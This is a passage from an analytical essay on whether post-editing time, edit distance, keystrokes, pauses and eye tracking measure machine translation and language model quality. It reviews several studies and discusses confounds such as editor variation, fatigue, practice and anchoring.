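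Across all 13 engines, each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.044 seconds more per word. Among the top eight, each point was associated with 0.514 seconds less, over three times the saving found in 2016. Zouhar and colleagues present the two figures to illustrate how uncertain the relationship is, and they warn against concluding that small improvements in a good engine speed up the work.

The published averages support this, because each slope depends heavily on one engine, which makes neither a sound basis for a forecast. Without M01, the overall slope changes from +0.044 to about −0.02. The −0.514 slope matches a line through the seven engines with the highest BLEU scores (the human translation may be the eighth system, left out of the fit). Without M06, the line through the remaining six instead rises by about 1.4 seconds per BLEU point.

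At the revision stage, reviewers took slightly longer over text drafted by an engine with a higher BLEU score, which the researchers could not explain. The severity of the errors that reviewers marked had no significant relationship with BLEU.

### How long a human translation takes to correct

The human translation provides the human baseline that Translated's series lacks, because the same professionals corrected it under the same conditions as the machine drafts. They spent 3.17 seconds per word on it and changed roughly one word in twelve, judging by the words shared between the versions before and after correction.

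This is about three times the one second per word that Translated associates with a perfect translation. The language, texts and timing rules all differ, so the comparison is loose. But one second per word isn't a safe baseline for real human work, because editors who expect to find something to fix will probably make changes.

The reviewers' times varied even more. They spent 5.31 seconds per word on the human translation when nobody had edited it first, and 2.32 when a post-editor had. So the time needed to correct the same human translation depended heavily on who corrected it and whether someone had already edited it.

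The reviewers also received M11's raw output, and this gives a direct test of Translated's singularity:

| | Human translation, unedited | M11 draft, unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Post-editors' time | 3.17 seconds per word | 8.01 seconds per word |
| Reviewers' time | 5.31 | 3.96 |
| Average error severity per sentence, according to reviewers | 0.59 | 0.83 |

M11 was far below human level as measured by the post-editors' times, but the reviewers' times implied that it had already passed that level in 2021. The reviewers marked more serious errors in M11's text than in the human translation, even though they spent less time on it.

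Some of this is probably chance, since the test used only eight documents. The instructions may also have contributed, because reviewers were told to fix only true errors and leave matters of taste alone. Reviewers may also have made fewer changes because they expected text that someone had already cleaned up. Whatever the cause, a company that announced the singularity based on one such comparison could get the result it wanted by choosing the stage at which to measure.

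### Differences between editors, few documents and BLEU's faults

The weak link between BLEU and time could mean that better neural drafts don't save time. It could also mean that the experiment was too small to show a saving, or that BLEU measures draft quality poorly.

The experiment's small size is a serious problem. Fifteen conditions and eight documents make 120 combinations, and 15 post-editors with eight documents each could cover each combination only once. If a slow editor received M06's version of the lease, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether the long editing time was due to the lease, the editor or M06.

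Some pairs of engines show how large these accidents probably were. M06 and M08 had BLEU scores less than a point apart, and editors changed their drafts by the same amount, but M06's took twice as long to edit. M09 and M10 had even closer scores, 37.40 and 37.44, but their editing times differed by a second per word. Differences between the drafts can hardly explain these gaps. The paper's 95% confidence intervals for the engines' times, mostly ±0.2 to ±0.4 seconds, don't appear to account for which editor received which document, so they are probably too narrow.

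Interruptions added more noise. One segment was recorded at 1,482 seconds per word. The researchers capped thinking time before the first edit at 10 seconds per word, and they acknowledge that the choice of rule significantly affects the result.

This variation could easily have hidden an effect as large as the one in 2016. The seven highest-scoring engines span less than two BLEU points, which at the 2016 rate of 0.16 seconds per point should produce a difference of about 0.3 seconds, but their actual times differ by more than 4 seconds. M01's result is harder to explain this way. At the 2016 rate, its drafts should have taken about 2 seconds longer than the best engines' drafts, but they took less time than the average. However, M01's figure also rests on only eight editor-document pairings.

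BLEU's faults seem to matter less here. The researchers also tried BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning using a neural language model, and its scores for the engines correlated almost perfectly with BLEU's (0.99). BLEU also predicted the amount of editing reasonably well, so its scores reflected real differences between the drafts. But the amount of editing was a poor guide to the time it took, which also depends on editors' habits. QE4PE, a later study in which some editors saw highlights on likely errors, also found large differences between individuals.

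Most plausibly, better neural drafts save some time, and an experiment with one editor per draft is too noisy to measure how much. This noise is a problem for anyone evaluating a new engine with a handful of translators, but less so with a sample as large as Translated's.

### Several editors on the same sentences

In *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019), five professionals each corrected the same 1,047 machine-translated English-to-Spanish segments. The translations came from 41 systems entered in research competitions between 2008 and 2012, so they were already old when the study appeared.

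The researchers ranked the segments by correction time per word and checked which other measures put them in a similar order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship:

| Measure | Correlation with average correction time | One editor's measure against the other four editors' time |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
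| HTER | 0.69 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| Crowd workers' ratings of meaning | 0.52 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| BLEU against an independent translation | 0.33 | – |
| Correction time itself | 1 | 0.58 to 0.63 |

Scarton and colleagues conclude that measurements from the editing task are the most reliable way to judge a draft that somebody will post-edit. This is convincing for predicting an agency's workload. But the first column makes the task-based measures look better than they are as evidence about quality, because keystrokes, HTER and time all come from the same editing sessions, and an editor who rewrites a sentence unnecessarily raises all three.

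The last column is a fairer test, because an editor's habits can't affect other people's times. On this test, HTER and keystrokes have almost no advantage over ratings from crowd workers who did no editing.

Even the time one editor took correlated only moderately with the others' times, at about 0.6. If all five editors resembled one another equally, this would imply a correlation of roughly 0.45 between any two of them, and a reliability of about 0.8 for the average of all five, where 1 means no noise. Correction time is therefore a fairly good guide to the effort a sentence requires only when it is averaged over several people.

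Some of what the editors agree about is the difficulty of the source sentence, though, rather than the quality of the draft.

These results conflict with the Czech experiment less than they seem to. Both studies found that BLEU is only weakly related to correction time. Scarton and colleagues also compared single sentences, which ranged from nearly perfect to unusable, while the Czech experiment compared engines, most of which were close in quality.

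### Large gaps between engines, and the effect of language

A large gap between engines does show up in correction time. In *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), 18 professionals translated the same 112 short English documents into six languages, with three people per language. In every language, each document was translated under three conditions: from scratch, from a Google Translate draft, and from a draft by mBART-50, a weaker open-source engine. Each translator worked in all three conditions, and none knew there were two engines.

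The median speeds convert to these times in seconds per word:

| Target language | From scratch | mBART-50 draft | Google draft | Google's BLEU lead over mBART-50 | Seconds saved per BLEU point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 17.1 | 0.05 |
| Dutch | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 0.10 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 0.03 |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 0.14 |
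| Vietnamese | 5.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 0.08 |

In all six languages, translators finished fastest when editing Google's drafts, slower when editing mBART-50's, and slowest when starting from scratch. A statistical model that allowed for differences between translators and sentences confirmed that Google's drafts saved more time than mBART-50's.

The savings per BLEU point are rough estimates, partly because the BLEU scores come from a larger set of sentences than the translators saw. But all six are below the 2016 figure of 0.16 seconds, and the largest is over four times the smallest, so the time saved per BLEU point doesn't seem to be constant.

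BLEU also failed to predict which languages would benefit most. Google scored highest in Vietnamese (45) and lowest in Dutch (29), yet its drafts raised speed by 32% in Vietnamese and 119% in Dutch. BLEU scores aren't really comparable across languages, because an engine has more ways to miss the exact form of a word when the language expresses more grammar within each word.

Any average across languages therefore depends heavily on which languages are included. A Ukrainian draft from Google took more than twice as long to correct as a Dutch one, though with three translators per language, individual differences may explain some of the gap. Times for translating from scratch varied just as widely, and only the Turkish translators were clearly faster than the Ukrainian ones after the statistical model accounted for individual differences. The comparison between engines is more reliable because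 the same translators corrected drafts from both.

The languages also differed in how many drafts needed no editing. Translators accepted about 25% of Google's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, but only about 3% of the Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones. Dropping unedited sentences, as Translated does, would hide much of this difference.

### Two groups of editors with the same engines

In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) show how much a correction-based score can depend on who does the correcting. Two groups edited abstracts of research papers on language technology, which three commercial engines had translated from English into French. One group was 16 researchers in the field, who mostly edited abstracts of their own papers. The other was four translators and linguists, including a student and teachers of translation. Both groups had the same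 instructions.

| | DeepL | Systran | eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTER, researchers | 13.8% | 19.7% | 24.4% |
| HTER, translators and linguists | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.6% |

Both groups put the engines in the same order, and so did specialists who marked the errors in the raw drafts. HTER worked for ranking engines within one group, but not as an absolute score. The group averages differed by more than 10 percentage points, and the best engine scored worse when the researchers edited its drafts than the worst engine did when the translators edited its drafts.

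The error counts suggest that the researchers' score was more accurate than the translators', even though translators learn to make only necessary changes. The specialists checked 24 abstracts that both groups had edited and found about 350 machine errors in each set of drafts. The researchers left 19% of these errors untouched, and the translators left 37%. The corrected texts averaged 87 out of 100 for the researchers and 78 for the translators, compared with 62 for the raw drafts.

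So the translators' HTER was low in large part because they left errors uncorrected, often in technical terms. The researchers' score was also an imperfect measure of the drafts' quality, because they replaced acceptable wording with other acceptable wording twice as often as the translators did (99 times, against 49), perhaps because they were editing their own work and had views on how it should sound.

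Minder and colleagues recorded editing times but didn't use them because they couldn't tell whether people had worked without interruption. One group had only four people, so the measured size of the gap is also only a rough estimate. Still, if a company's pool of editors gradually shifted from subject experts to generalists, its HTER could halve with no change in the engine.

### Grammar tools and language models

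The same approach works outside translation. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) had eight professional editors correct 5,789 English sentences in three versions: the original, and the output of two automatic grammar tools from 2019 and 2020. A different editor handled each version of a sentence. The original sentences took 31.2 seconds on average to correct, and the tools' versions took 26.8 and 27.5.

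The tools therefore saved about 4 of the 31 seconds, and much of the remaining time was probably spent on reading and judgement. When the researchers modelled the times, rewriting and punctuation changes added the most, and sentences that needed no correction took less time. Their best model included the type and number of edits and the length of the sentence, but it explained only about a third of the variation.

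Vadehra and colleagues then used the model to estimate correction times for 33 grammar tools and compared the results with people's quality rankings. In two sets of rankings, people preferred the tools with the shortest estimated times. In two other sets, the relationship was weak and slightly reversed. One likely reason is that people tend to prefer fluent rewrites, such as those of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. These rewrites contain two or three times as many edits and differ more from the standard answers that the researchers used to estimate the times, so a tool's estimated time can rise even when readers think its output has improved.

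Most experiments with modern language models have used a different set-up. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators short English texts to translate into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Merali randomly assigned each translator to work alone or with one of 13 language models, which differed in training compute (the amount of calculation used to build them). Translators could use their model as they liked, so the recorded time covered the whole job instead of the correction of a fixed draft.

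Each tenfold increase in training compute cut translation time by 12.3%, or by about 9% when the analysis used logarithms of the times. Graders also rated the results 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale, so people weren't simply getting careless. This is strong evidence that better models speed up translation.

But nearly all of the saving went to slower translators. Those who had taken longer than the median on an initial task without AI saved 21.1% per tenfold increase. The faster half saved 4.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A company that assigns its work to fast, experienced people might therefore see little change as the models improve.

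A second paper with the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) applied the method to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks included revising financial reports and evaluating contracts with suppliers. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute alone cut it by an estimated 6%, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

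For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had experts grade the quality of the models' unaided answers on a scale from 0 to 7. Scores rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6. Work by people using a model scored about 4.35, whichever model they had. People improved on the answers of weak models, which scored around 3.5 alone, but with the strongest models their work was worse than the model's own.

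They also had a financial reason to do better, since a grade of 5 doubled their pay. Submitting the strongest models' answers unchanged would usually have earned the bonus. Participants may have written worse prompts than the researcher did and so never seen answers that good. If they did see them, their editing lowered the quality, and the time they spent on it can't have measured what was wrong with the draft.

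These models date from 2022 to 2025 and are well behind current ones. A much better test of correction time as a measure of AI capability would use a fixed set of drafts from several recent language models, include a human translation, and have several translators edit each draft. No such experiment seems to have appeared.

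## Keystrokes, pauses, eye movements and fatigue

A correction time shows how long an editor spent on a sentence but not what the editor was doing. To find out, researchers log every keystroke and sometimes track the editor's eyes with a camera. These recordings can distinguish a minute of puzzling over one word from a minute of steady retyping.

### Keystroke logs and pauses

A keystroke logger records each key press and its time. The log includes changes that the editor later undid, so it captures physical work that HTER misses. Researchers also count production units, which are stretches of continuous typing between pauses.

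Researchers treat pauses as a sign of thinking, but they have to decide how long a gap must be to count as one. Many use one or two seconds, while Lacruz and colleagues argue for 0.3 seconds. That is still longer than the gaps between letters in routine typing, which are often up to about 0.15 seconds. Difficult edits tend to produce clusters of short pauses that a one-second threshold would miss.

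Suppose an editor spends $T$ seconds on a sentence of $W$ words and makes $n$ pauses, which last $P$ seconds in total. Three measures are common:

$$\text{pause ratio}=\frac{P}{T}\qquad \text{pauses per word}=\frac{n}{W}\qquad \text{average pause ratio}=\frac{P/n}{T/W}$$

The average pause ratio equals the pause ratio divided by the number of pauses per word, so it falls when the same amount of pausing is split into more pauses. For example, two editors each spend 60 seconds on a 20-word sentence, 40 of them pausing. The first makes two pauses of 20 seconds each, and the second makes 20 pauses of 2 seconds each. Both have a pause ratio of 0.67, but the average pause ratio is 6.7 for the first editor and 0.67 for the second.

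According to Lacruz and colleagues, many pauses per word and a low average pause ratio both indicate hard mental work, so the editor with 20 short pauses was probably working harder. In their experiment, five translation students corrected Spanish-to-English drafts of TED talks. As the researchers had expected, errors that required a look at the source text predicted pauses per word better than mechanical errors did.

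Still, a pause could be thinking, reading, looking up a term or staring out of the window, and a keystroke log can't show which.

### Eye tracking

An eye tracker estimates which point on the screen a person is looking at. During reading, the eyes jump from place to place, with brief rests called fixations. Researchers usually treat more or longer fixations as a sign of greater mental effort.

People translating from scratch look mostly at the source text, whereas post-editors look mostly at the draft, according to earlier studies cited in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019). An editor who rarely looks at the source is unlikely to notice a fluent mistranslation.

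Eye tracking is hard in an ordinary office. The recorded gaze position often drifts to a neighbouring line, and the equipment needs steady light and repeated calibration. Most eye-tracking evidence on post-editing therefore comes from small groups in laboratories.

### Which errors raise which kind of effort

*Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact on Post-editing Effort* (2017), by Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues, is one of the most detailed of these laboratory studies. Thirteen professional translators and ten master's students corrected Google's Dutch translations of eight short English news texts to publishable quality. A keystroke logger and an eye tracker recorded them correcting 721 sentences in total.

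Two of the researchers had already marked the errors in the drafts and given each a weight from 0 to 4, depending on how badly it damaged the text. They then compared the error weight per word with seven measures of effort:

| Measure | Change per extra point of error weight per word | Error types with the clearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time per word | +3.5 seconds | Coherence |
| Fixations per word | +10 | Coherence, meaning shifts |
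| Average length of a fixation | No clear change | Meaning shifts (students only) |
| Production units per word | +0.3 | Word order (borderline) |
| Pause ratio | No clear change | None |
| Average pause ratio | −2.3 | None |
| HTER | +31 percentage points | Agreement, meaning shifts, spelling (students) |

Most coherence errors are places where the text makes no logical sense. The "meaning shifts" in the table are mistranslations that fit no narrower category. For example, the English text said "donned shades", meaning put on sunglasses, and the Dutch draft said "created shadows". The researchers classed the wrong verb ("created") as a meaning shift and the wrong noun ("shadows") as a word-sense error, which is a separate category.

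Professionals took 9.9 seconds longer per word for each point of coherence error weight per word. At that rate, a single coherence error of the maximum weight, 4, adds about 40 seconds to a sentence of any length. An agreement error of weight 1 in a 20-word sentence raises HTER by about 3.6 points, a little less than one edit, but agreement errors had no clear effect on time.

So HTER and correction time respond to partly different faults. An engine that stopped making agreement errors but still wrote illogical sentences would improve its HTER much more than its correction time. Something similar may have happened with Dell's Korean drafts, which needed far fewer edits after 18 months but took slightly longer to correct.

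The findings on specific error types are tentative. The drafts had only 63 sentences, and the researchers compared over a dozen types of error with seven measures. They also estimated each type's effect without holding the others constant, so some of the 40 seconds may be due to other errors in the same sentences. The drafts date from January 2014, before Google introduced its neural system, and the mix of errors has changed since.

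The seven measures also overlap more than they appear to in the table. Daems and colleagues recorded an average of 18.3 fixations per word for professionals, each lasting about 0.24 seconds. Fixations therefore took up about 4.4 of the 4.6 seconds that professionals spent on each word. The number of fixations is nearly another measure of time, so its agreement with time adds little independent support.

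Students and professionals differed less than the researchers expected. Students took 4.8 seconds per word, and the two groups changed about the same amount of text. Coherence errors seemed to slow professionals more, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). A coherence error of maximum weight added about 24 seconds for students. Professionals may have spent longer on these errors because they tried harder to fix them. Meaning shifts lengthened students' fixations but not professionals', perhaps because professionals deal with such problems more routinely.

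Students also spent a larger share of their time pausing, 85% on average against 78% for professionals. But the medians were almost the same, 87% and 86%, so the gap comes mainly from a minority of sentences on which professionals hardly paused.

The professionals had 2 to 18 years of experience as translators, but none had ever post-edited a whole text, so the small differences don't show that experience is unimportant in post-editing.

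### Few edits that take a long time

In *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, Koponen, Aziz and colleagues (2012) looked for sentences that took a long time to correct even though little in them changed. Eight editors, mostly professional translators, each corrected 203 English-to-Spanish drafts from eight machine translation systems. For each editor, the researchers picked four sentences that had few changes but took a long time per word, and compared them with four of similar length and HTER that the same editor had corrected at normal or high speed.

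| Share of corrected errors | 32 slow sentences | 32 faster sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Right word in the wrong form | 10% | 18% |
| Wrong word, same part of speech | 16% | 20% |
| Wrong word, different part of speech | 9% | 5% |
| Untranslated word | 4% | 2% |
| Missing word | 22% | 17% |
| Mistranslated idiom | 4% | 2% |
| Phrase in the wrong place | 8% | 6% |

The slow sentences had more errors that obscured their structure or meaning. One system translated "at odds" as "at probabilities", and another turned a man called Stanley Brand into "the brand of Stanley". Correcting the name takes a few keystrokes, but first the editor has to realise that it is a name. Names mistranslated this way appeared only in the slow sentences.

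These results support Translated's argument that edit distance overrates some drafts. They are only suggestive, because many of the differences are just a few errors, and some sentences may have been slow because the editor was interrupted. The researchers also counted only errors that somebody corrected, so neither column includes fluent mistakes that everyone missed.

Koponen and colleagues also ranked the eight systems by each measure and compared these rankings with an official one based on human judgements. Time per sentence agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.95, followed by time per word (0.83), HTER (0.74) and keystrokes (0.67). This is encouraging for correction time, but with only eight systems, the differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance. Time per sentence also depends on sentence length, which has nothing to do with the system, so its lead over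 time per word is probably due to chance.

Keystrokes may have done worst because they depend so much on how people edit. Some editors moved the machine's words around, while others typed a new version and deleted the old one, even where the words were the same. One of the slower editors made few changes and used fewer keystrokes than the two fastest, apparently planning each correction before typing it. Counting that editor's keystrokes would make a draft seem easy to correct even though it took a long time.

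### When the measures disagree

The measures can also give different estimates of how much work a machine draft saves. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021) had ten professionals translate 200 sentences from English news articles into Hindi. Each person translated half of the sentences from scratch and corrected a neural engine's drafts of the rest. The researchers counted any gap of over a second as a pause.

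| | From scratch | Post-editing | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 359 words per hour | 979 words per hour | 63% less time |
| Keystrokes per source character | 1.33 | 0.54 | −59% |
| Pauses per sentence | 31 | 12 | −63% |
| Average length of a pause | – | – | +12% (not significant) |
| Pause before the first action | 35 seconds | 37 seconds | +5% (not significant) |

The increase in average pause length during post-editing could be chance. If it is real, there is a simpler explanation than post-editing being harder. Someone translating from scratch often stops briefly to choose the next word. A draft removes many of these short pauses, which raises the average even if no single pause gets longer. The average length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of total mental effort.

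The opening pause, before a translator's first action, is more useful for interpreting a trend in correction time. It lasted about as long with a draft as without one, but the rest of the work was much shorter with a draft, so the pause must have more than doubled as a share of total time. As drafts improve, reading and deciding take up a larger share of correction time, because a better draft shortens them much less than it shortens repair.

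The saving averaged 63% but varied widely between people. Speed rose by over 400% for two translators and fell by 7% for another. The people who gained most tended to be those who accepted more drafts unchanged. The translator who slowed down edited every draft, while the two who improved most left 20% and 25% of drafts unchanged. Good judgement or carelessness would produce this pattern. Ahsan and colleagues had five people compare 47 pairs of translations and found no significant difference in quality between the two ways of working, but a sample this small could miss a moderate difference.

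These figures exclude one of the ten translators, who left 68% of the drafts unchanged, almost three times the next highest share. The researchers had good reason to be suspicious of this translator's work. If a company judged the machine by how little its drafts were edited, a translator who worked this way would make its output look excellent.

Jia and colleagues found a different kind of disagreement in a study of 30 translation students working from English into Chinese. Post-editing was significantly faster than translating from scratch for a patient leaflet and a dishwasher manual, but not for two promotional brochures. Judging by pauses, however, post-editing took significantly less mental effort for both kinds of text. A company that measured only time would conclude that the brochure drafts were of little use, although they made the work easier.

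The screen recordings also showed that six students who were supposed to translate from scratch had run the whole text through machine translation and pasted in the result. The researchers removed those tasks. If they had measured only time, they would have counted these as unusually fast human translations.

### Predicting time from the edits

The edits don't seem to determine most of the effort, which makes it hard to estimate correction time from the draft and the corrected text alone. Vadehra and colleagues tried this with their grammar-correction data. Their best models explained about a third of the variation and were off by an average of 16 to 19 seconds, for sentences that took around 28 seconds to correct.

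A model that distinguished 24 types of edit, such as spelling and verb tense, predicted editing times only slightly better than one that distinguished insertions, deletions and replacements (a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times, against 0.559). This suggests that most of the unexplained variation comes from something other than the type of edit.

The ranking of edit types puts rewriting and punctuation at the top. Each figure shows the effect of a typical variation in how often that edit occurred, so common edits can rank above slower but rarer ones. Punctuation scored 4.6 seconds and word order 1.6, but this doesn't mean that fixing a comma takes longer than rearranging a sentence.

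The model's inputs also did not include who was editing or how long they had been working. The eight editors corrected sentences in batches of 50, and at 28 seconds per sentence, a batch takes over 20 minutes. By the end, an editor could well be more practised or more tired.

### Fatigue can raise or lower correction time

A tired editor may work more slowly, which raises the recorded time. But they may also notice fewer errors and so make fewer corrections, which lowers it.

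Suppose every draft is 20 words long and contains one error. Reading a draft takes 20 seconds, and working out and typing the correction takes another 30 if the editor notices the error. A fresh editor notices 90% of errors, so the average time per draft is $20+0.9\times 30=47$ seconds.

| Editor | Average time per sentence | Time per word | Errors left in 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 47 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 10 |
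| Tired: 15% slower, just as careful | 54 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Tired: same speed, notices 60% of errors | 38 | 1.9 | 40 |
| Tired: 15% slower, notices 60% of errors | 44 | 2.2 | 40 |

In the last row, the editor does everything more slowly than when fresh but finishes sooner, because they miss so many errors. Someone who saw only the times would conclude that the drafts had improved.

Keystroke logs and eye tracking could help separate these effects. Longer gaps between the letters of a familiar word suggest that the editor has slowed down, since draft quality should have little effect on them. An editor who looks at the source text less often may be checking less carefully, or may have less reason to look because the draft is good. Only a check of the finished text can show whether the editor missed anything.

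Psychologists often find that people monitoring a display for rare signals become worse at detecting them as the session goes on. This is a reason to expect a similar decline in post-editing, which researchers could test for by comparing the errors people miss early and late in a session. The size of the effect can't be inferred from the monitoring studies, because post-editors set their own pace, can reread a sentence, and break up the checking with typing, all of which might help them stay alert.

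Fatigue distorts a trend over several years mainly if the share of editing done while tired changes. If a fifth of all editing always happened at the end of a long day, fatigue would affect every year's average in about the same way. But better drafts let people get through more sentences in a day, and editors may then spend more of the day checking. If that makes them less careful, correction time could fall further than the better drafts alone would explain.

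### Task order, practice and breaks

Practice usually makes people faster, so researchers vary the order of tasks to keep it from favouring one condition. In the Dutch study, participants translated from scratch before post-editing in one session and did the reverse in the other. They also did warm-up tasks and could rest between texts. These steps made the comparison fairer, but the study did not measure the effects of practice or fatigue, because its statistical models included neither the session nor the time of day.

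In the Chinese experiment, the order of the texts wasn't fully balanced. Every student worked on the leaflet and the manual in one session and on the brochures a week later, when they had more practice at both tasks and with the software. Post-editing saved significant time only in the earlier session, which could be because of the type of text, the added practice or both. Giving half the students the brochures first would have separated the two effects.

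The texts can also change over the course of a study. The English-Hindi experiment lasted five days, and sentences averaged 23.8 words over the first three days but 20.2 over the last two. The shorter sentences alone would probably have reduced the seconds spent per sentence, which would have looked like progress. Measuring seconds per word removes much of this problem, though longer sentences may also be harder per word.

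Breaks also add to the recorded time if they fall in the middle of a sentence. Rests between sentences aren't recorded, but they may make the next few sentences faster to correct. A cut-off removes only the longest rests. Vadehra and colleagues used a cut-off of 250 seconds, which excluded about 2% of the corrections.

Over several years, practice could matter much more than any of this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that editors save 5% of their time whenever their total experience of post-editing doubles. Someone who goes from 10,000 words of experience to a million has doubled it about 6.6 times, and would fall from 3.5 seconds per word to

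$$3.5\times 0.95^{6.6}\approx 2.5$$

with no change in the drafts. That would be two thirds of the fall that Translated reported between 2015 and 2022. The true learning rate could be much lower, and the arrival of new translators would partly offset it in a company's average. But for any one translator who stayed throughout, experience grew at the same time as the engines improved, so that person's times can't show how much each contributed.

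Translated could estimate the effect of practice from its existing records by comparing the first thousand sentences post-edited by translators who started in 2015 with the first thousand by those who started in 2022, on similar texts. If the 2022 group needed much less effort to correct the sentences, the difference would be hard to attribute to practice on the job, although they may have learned to post-edit at university or for another agency.

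## Priming and anchoring in edited text

The draft can affect how much an editor changes, however practised or rested the editor is. Priming is the tendency to reuse wording or structure that one has just seen, so an editor tends to build the corrected sentence from the machine's words. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to a starting value or suggestion, so in post-editing the editor's idea of an acceptable translation moves towards the draft.

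### How each effect reduces the number of edits

Suppose a French source text says that a parliamentary committee postponed its meeting for lack of a quorum. The machine's draft reads "The commission took the decision to postpone the meeting for lack of quorum." A translator who had never seen the draft might have written "The committee put off the meeting because too few members attended." The HTER depends on what the translator does with the draft:

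| What the translator does | Word edits | HTER |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the draft's wording and types their own version | 11 | 100% |
| Reuses the draft's wording (priming) and changes only "commission" to "committee" | 1 | 8% |
| Also notices "commission", which they would never have chosen, and decides it is close enough (anchoring) | 0 | 0% |

The draft is the same in all three rows. Priming does little harm to HTER, because Snover and colleagues wanted annotators to stay close to the draft anyway. Anchoring is more of a problem, because the editor has stopped applying the standard the score depends on. Both effects also save time, because reusing words means less composing and typing, and a lower standard leaves less to repair.

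A simple formula shows when anchoring would distort a trend. Let $s$ be the standard an editor would apply without a draft, $q$ the quality of the draft, and $w$ the fraction of the way that the editor's standard moves towards the draft. The editor then improves the draft by

$$(1-w)(s-q)$$

With a standard of 90 and a draft of 70, an unanchored editor improves the draft by 20 points, while an editor with $w=0.5$ improves it by 10 and stops at 80. If $w$ is the same every year, the measured editing falls by the same percentage as the editing needed, so the trend is right even though each year's figure is too low. But if $w$ rises, editing falls even when the quality of the drafts stays the same. $w$ could rise as drafts become more fluent or people come to trust AI more.

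### Evidence that final texts resemble the draft

Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, tested for priming directly. They hired 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Each translated the same 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, some from scratch and the rest with a Google Translate draft they could delete.

Post-editing was significantly faster in all three languages, but six of the 16 German translators were faster on average without a draft. The paper doesn't report how much time post-editing saved. Crowd workers then compared pairs of translations of the same sentence, seeing only the source, a reference translation and the two candidates. They ranked the post-edited versions higher in all three languages, though the evidence was weaker for German.

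To look for priming, Green and colleagues measured the edit distance between Google's draft and every final translation, including those by people who had not seen the draft. The unaided translations served as a baseline, because some sentences have one obvious translation that a person and a machine would both produce. Translations by people who had seen the draft were significantly closer to it in all three languages. They still differed from both the draft and the unaided translations, so the translators were doing more than approving the draft.

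This is good evidence that the draft influenced the wording. But an editor who keeps wording because it is good also ends up close to the draft, so the distances can't show whether the influence was harmful.

Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, asked what kind of traces the machine leaves. Researchers have long observed that translations differ from texts originally written in the same language. They tend to be simpler (simplification), more standardised (normalisation) and marked by the source language (interference). Toral checked whether post-editing makes these tendencies stronger, using four measures:

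- Lexical variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A lower value suggests simplification.
- Lexical density is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A lower value also suggests simplification.
- Length difference is the gap in length between a translation and its source, as a fraction of the source's length. A smaller gap suggests interference and, because sentence lengths become more uniform, normalisation.
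- Structural distance compares the order of word classes, such as noun and verb, with typical patterns in the source and target languages. A lower value means the translation is more like the source language, another sign of interference.

For the last measure, Toral used perplexity, which is higher when a statistical model predicts a text less well. The structural distance is a translation's perplexity under a model of the source language's word-class patterns minus its perplexity under a model of the target language's.

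The three datasets cover five translation directions, one of them twice. The figures show how post-edited text differed from human translation:

| Dataset and direction | Lexical variety | Lexical density | Length difference | Structural distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taraxü news, German to English | −2.1% | −1.0% | −38.5% | −13.8% |
| Taraxü news, English to German | −1.8% | −2.5% | −33.4% | −11.3% |
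| Taraxü news, Spanish to German | −1.3% | −4.3% | −25.2% | −8.6% |
| IWSLT subtitles, English to German | −3.9% | −3.5% | −3.4% | −6.3% |
| IWSLT subtitles, English to French | −1.2% | −1.2% | +6.7% | −2.0% |
| Microsoft news, Chinese to English | −4.8% | −0.5% | −9.9% | −3.3% |

Post-edited text has the lower value in 23 of the 24 comparisons, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Toral concludes that post-edited text is simpler, more normalised and closer to the source language.

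The first two datasets aren't ideal for this. In Taraxü, the human translations were made from Czech originals and the machine translations from German, English or Spanish versions, which may explain part of the large differences in length. In the subtitle dataset, the post-editors were professionals, but the human translators were not necessarily. Both datasets also used light post-editing, so the editors were instructed to stay close to the draft.

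The Chinese-to-English data are better, because professionals did both the translation and the post-editing, and the post-editing was full. The effects are modest. Lexical variety fell 4.8% from 0.14, or by about seven different words per thousand words of text.

Editors also removed much of what distinguished the machine's output. In the first five rows, raw machine translations had 3% to 11% less lexical variety than human ones, and between 19% and 70% of that gap remained after post-editing. (In the Chinese data, the raw output came from a different engine than the drafts.)

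The subtitles give the most informative result because editors worked on both statistical and neural drafts of the same texts. In German, lexical variety was 3.5% below human translation when editors started from statistical drafts and 4.2% below when they started from neural ones. In French, it was 0.7% and 1.9% below. The raw neural drafts were also less varied than the raw statistical ones, so the vocabulary of the final text depended on which engine had produced the draft.

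Neural systems nevertheless had the better HTER in this dataset. An agency that judged engines by HTER would have seen an improvement but missed the slightly narrower vocabulary of the texts edited from neural drafts. Those texts did have more natural word order, so the better HTER at least partly reflected a real improvement.

### Good drafts deserve few edits

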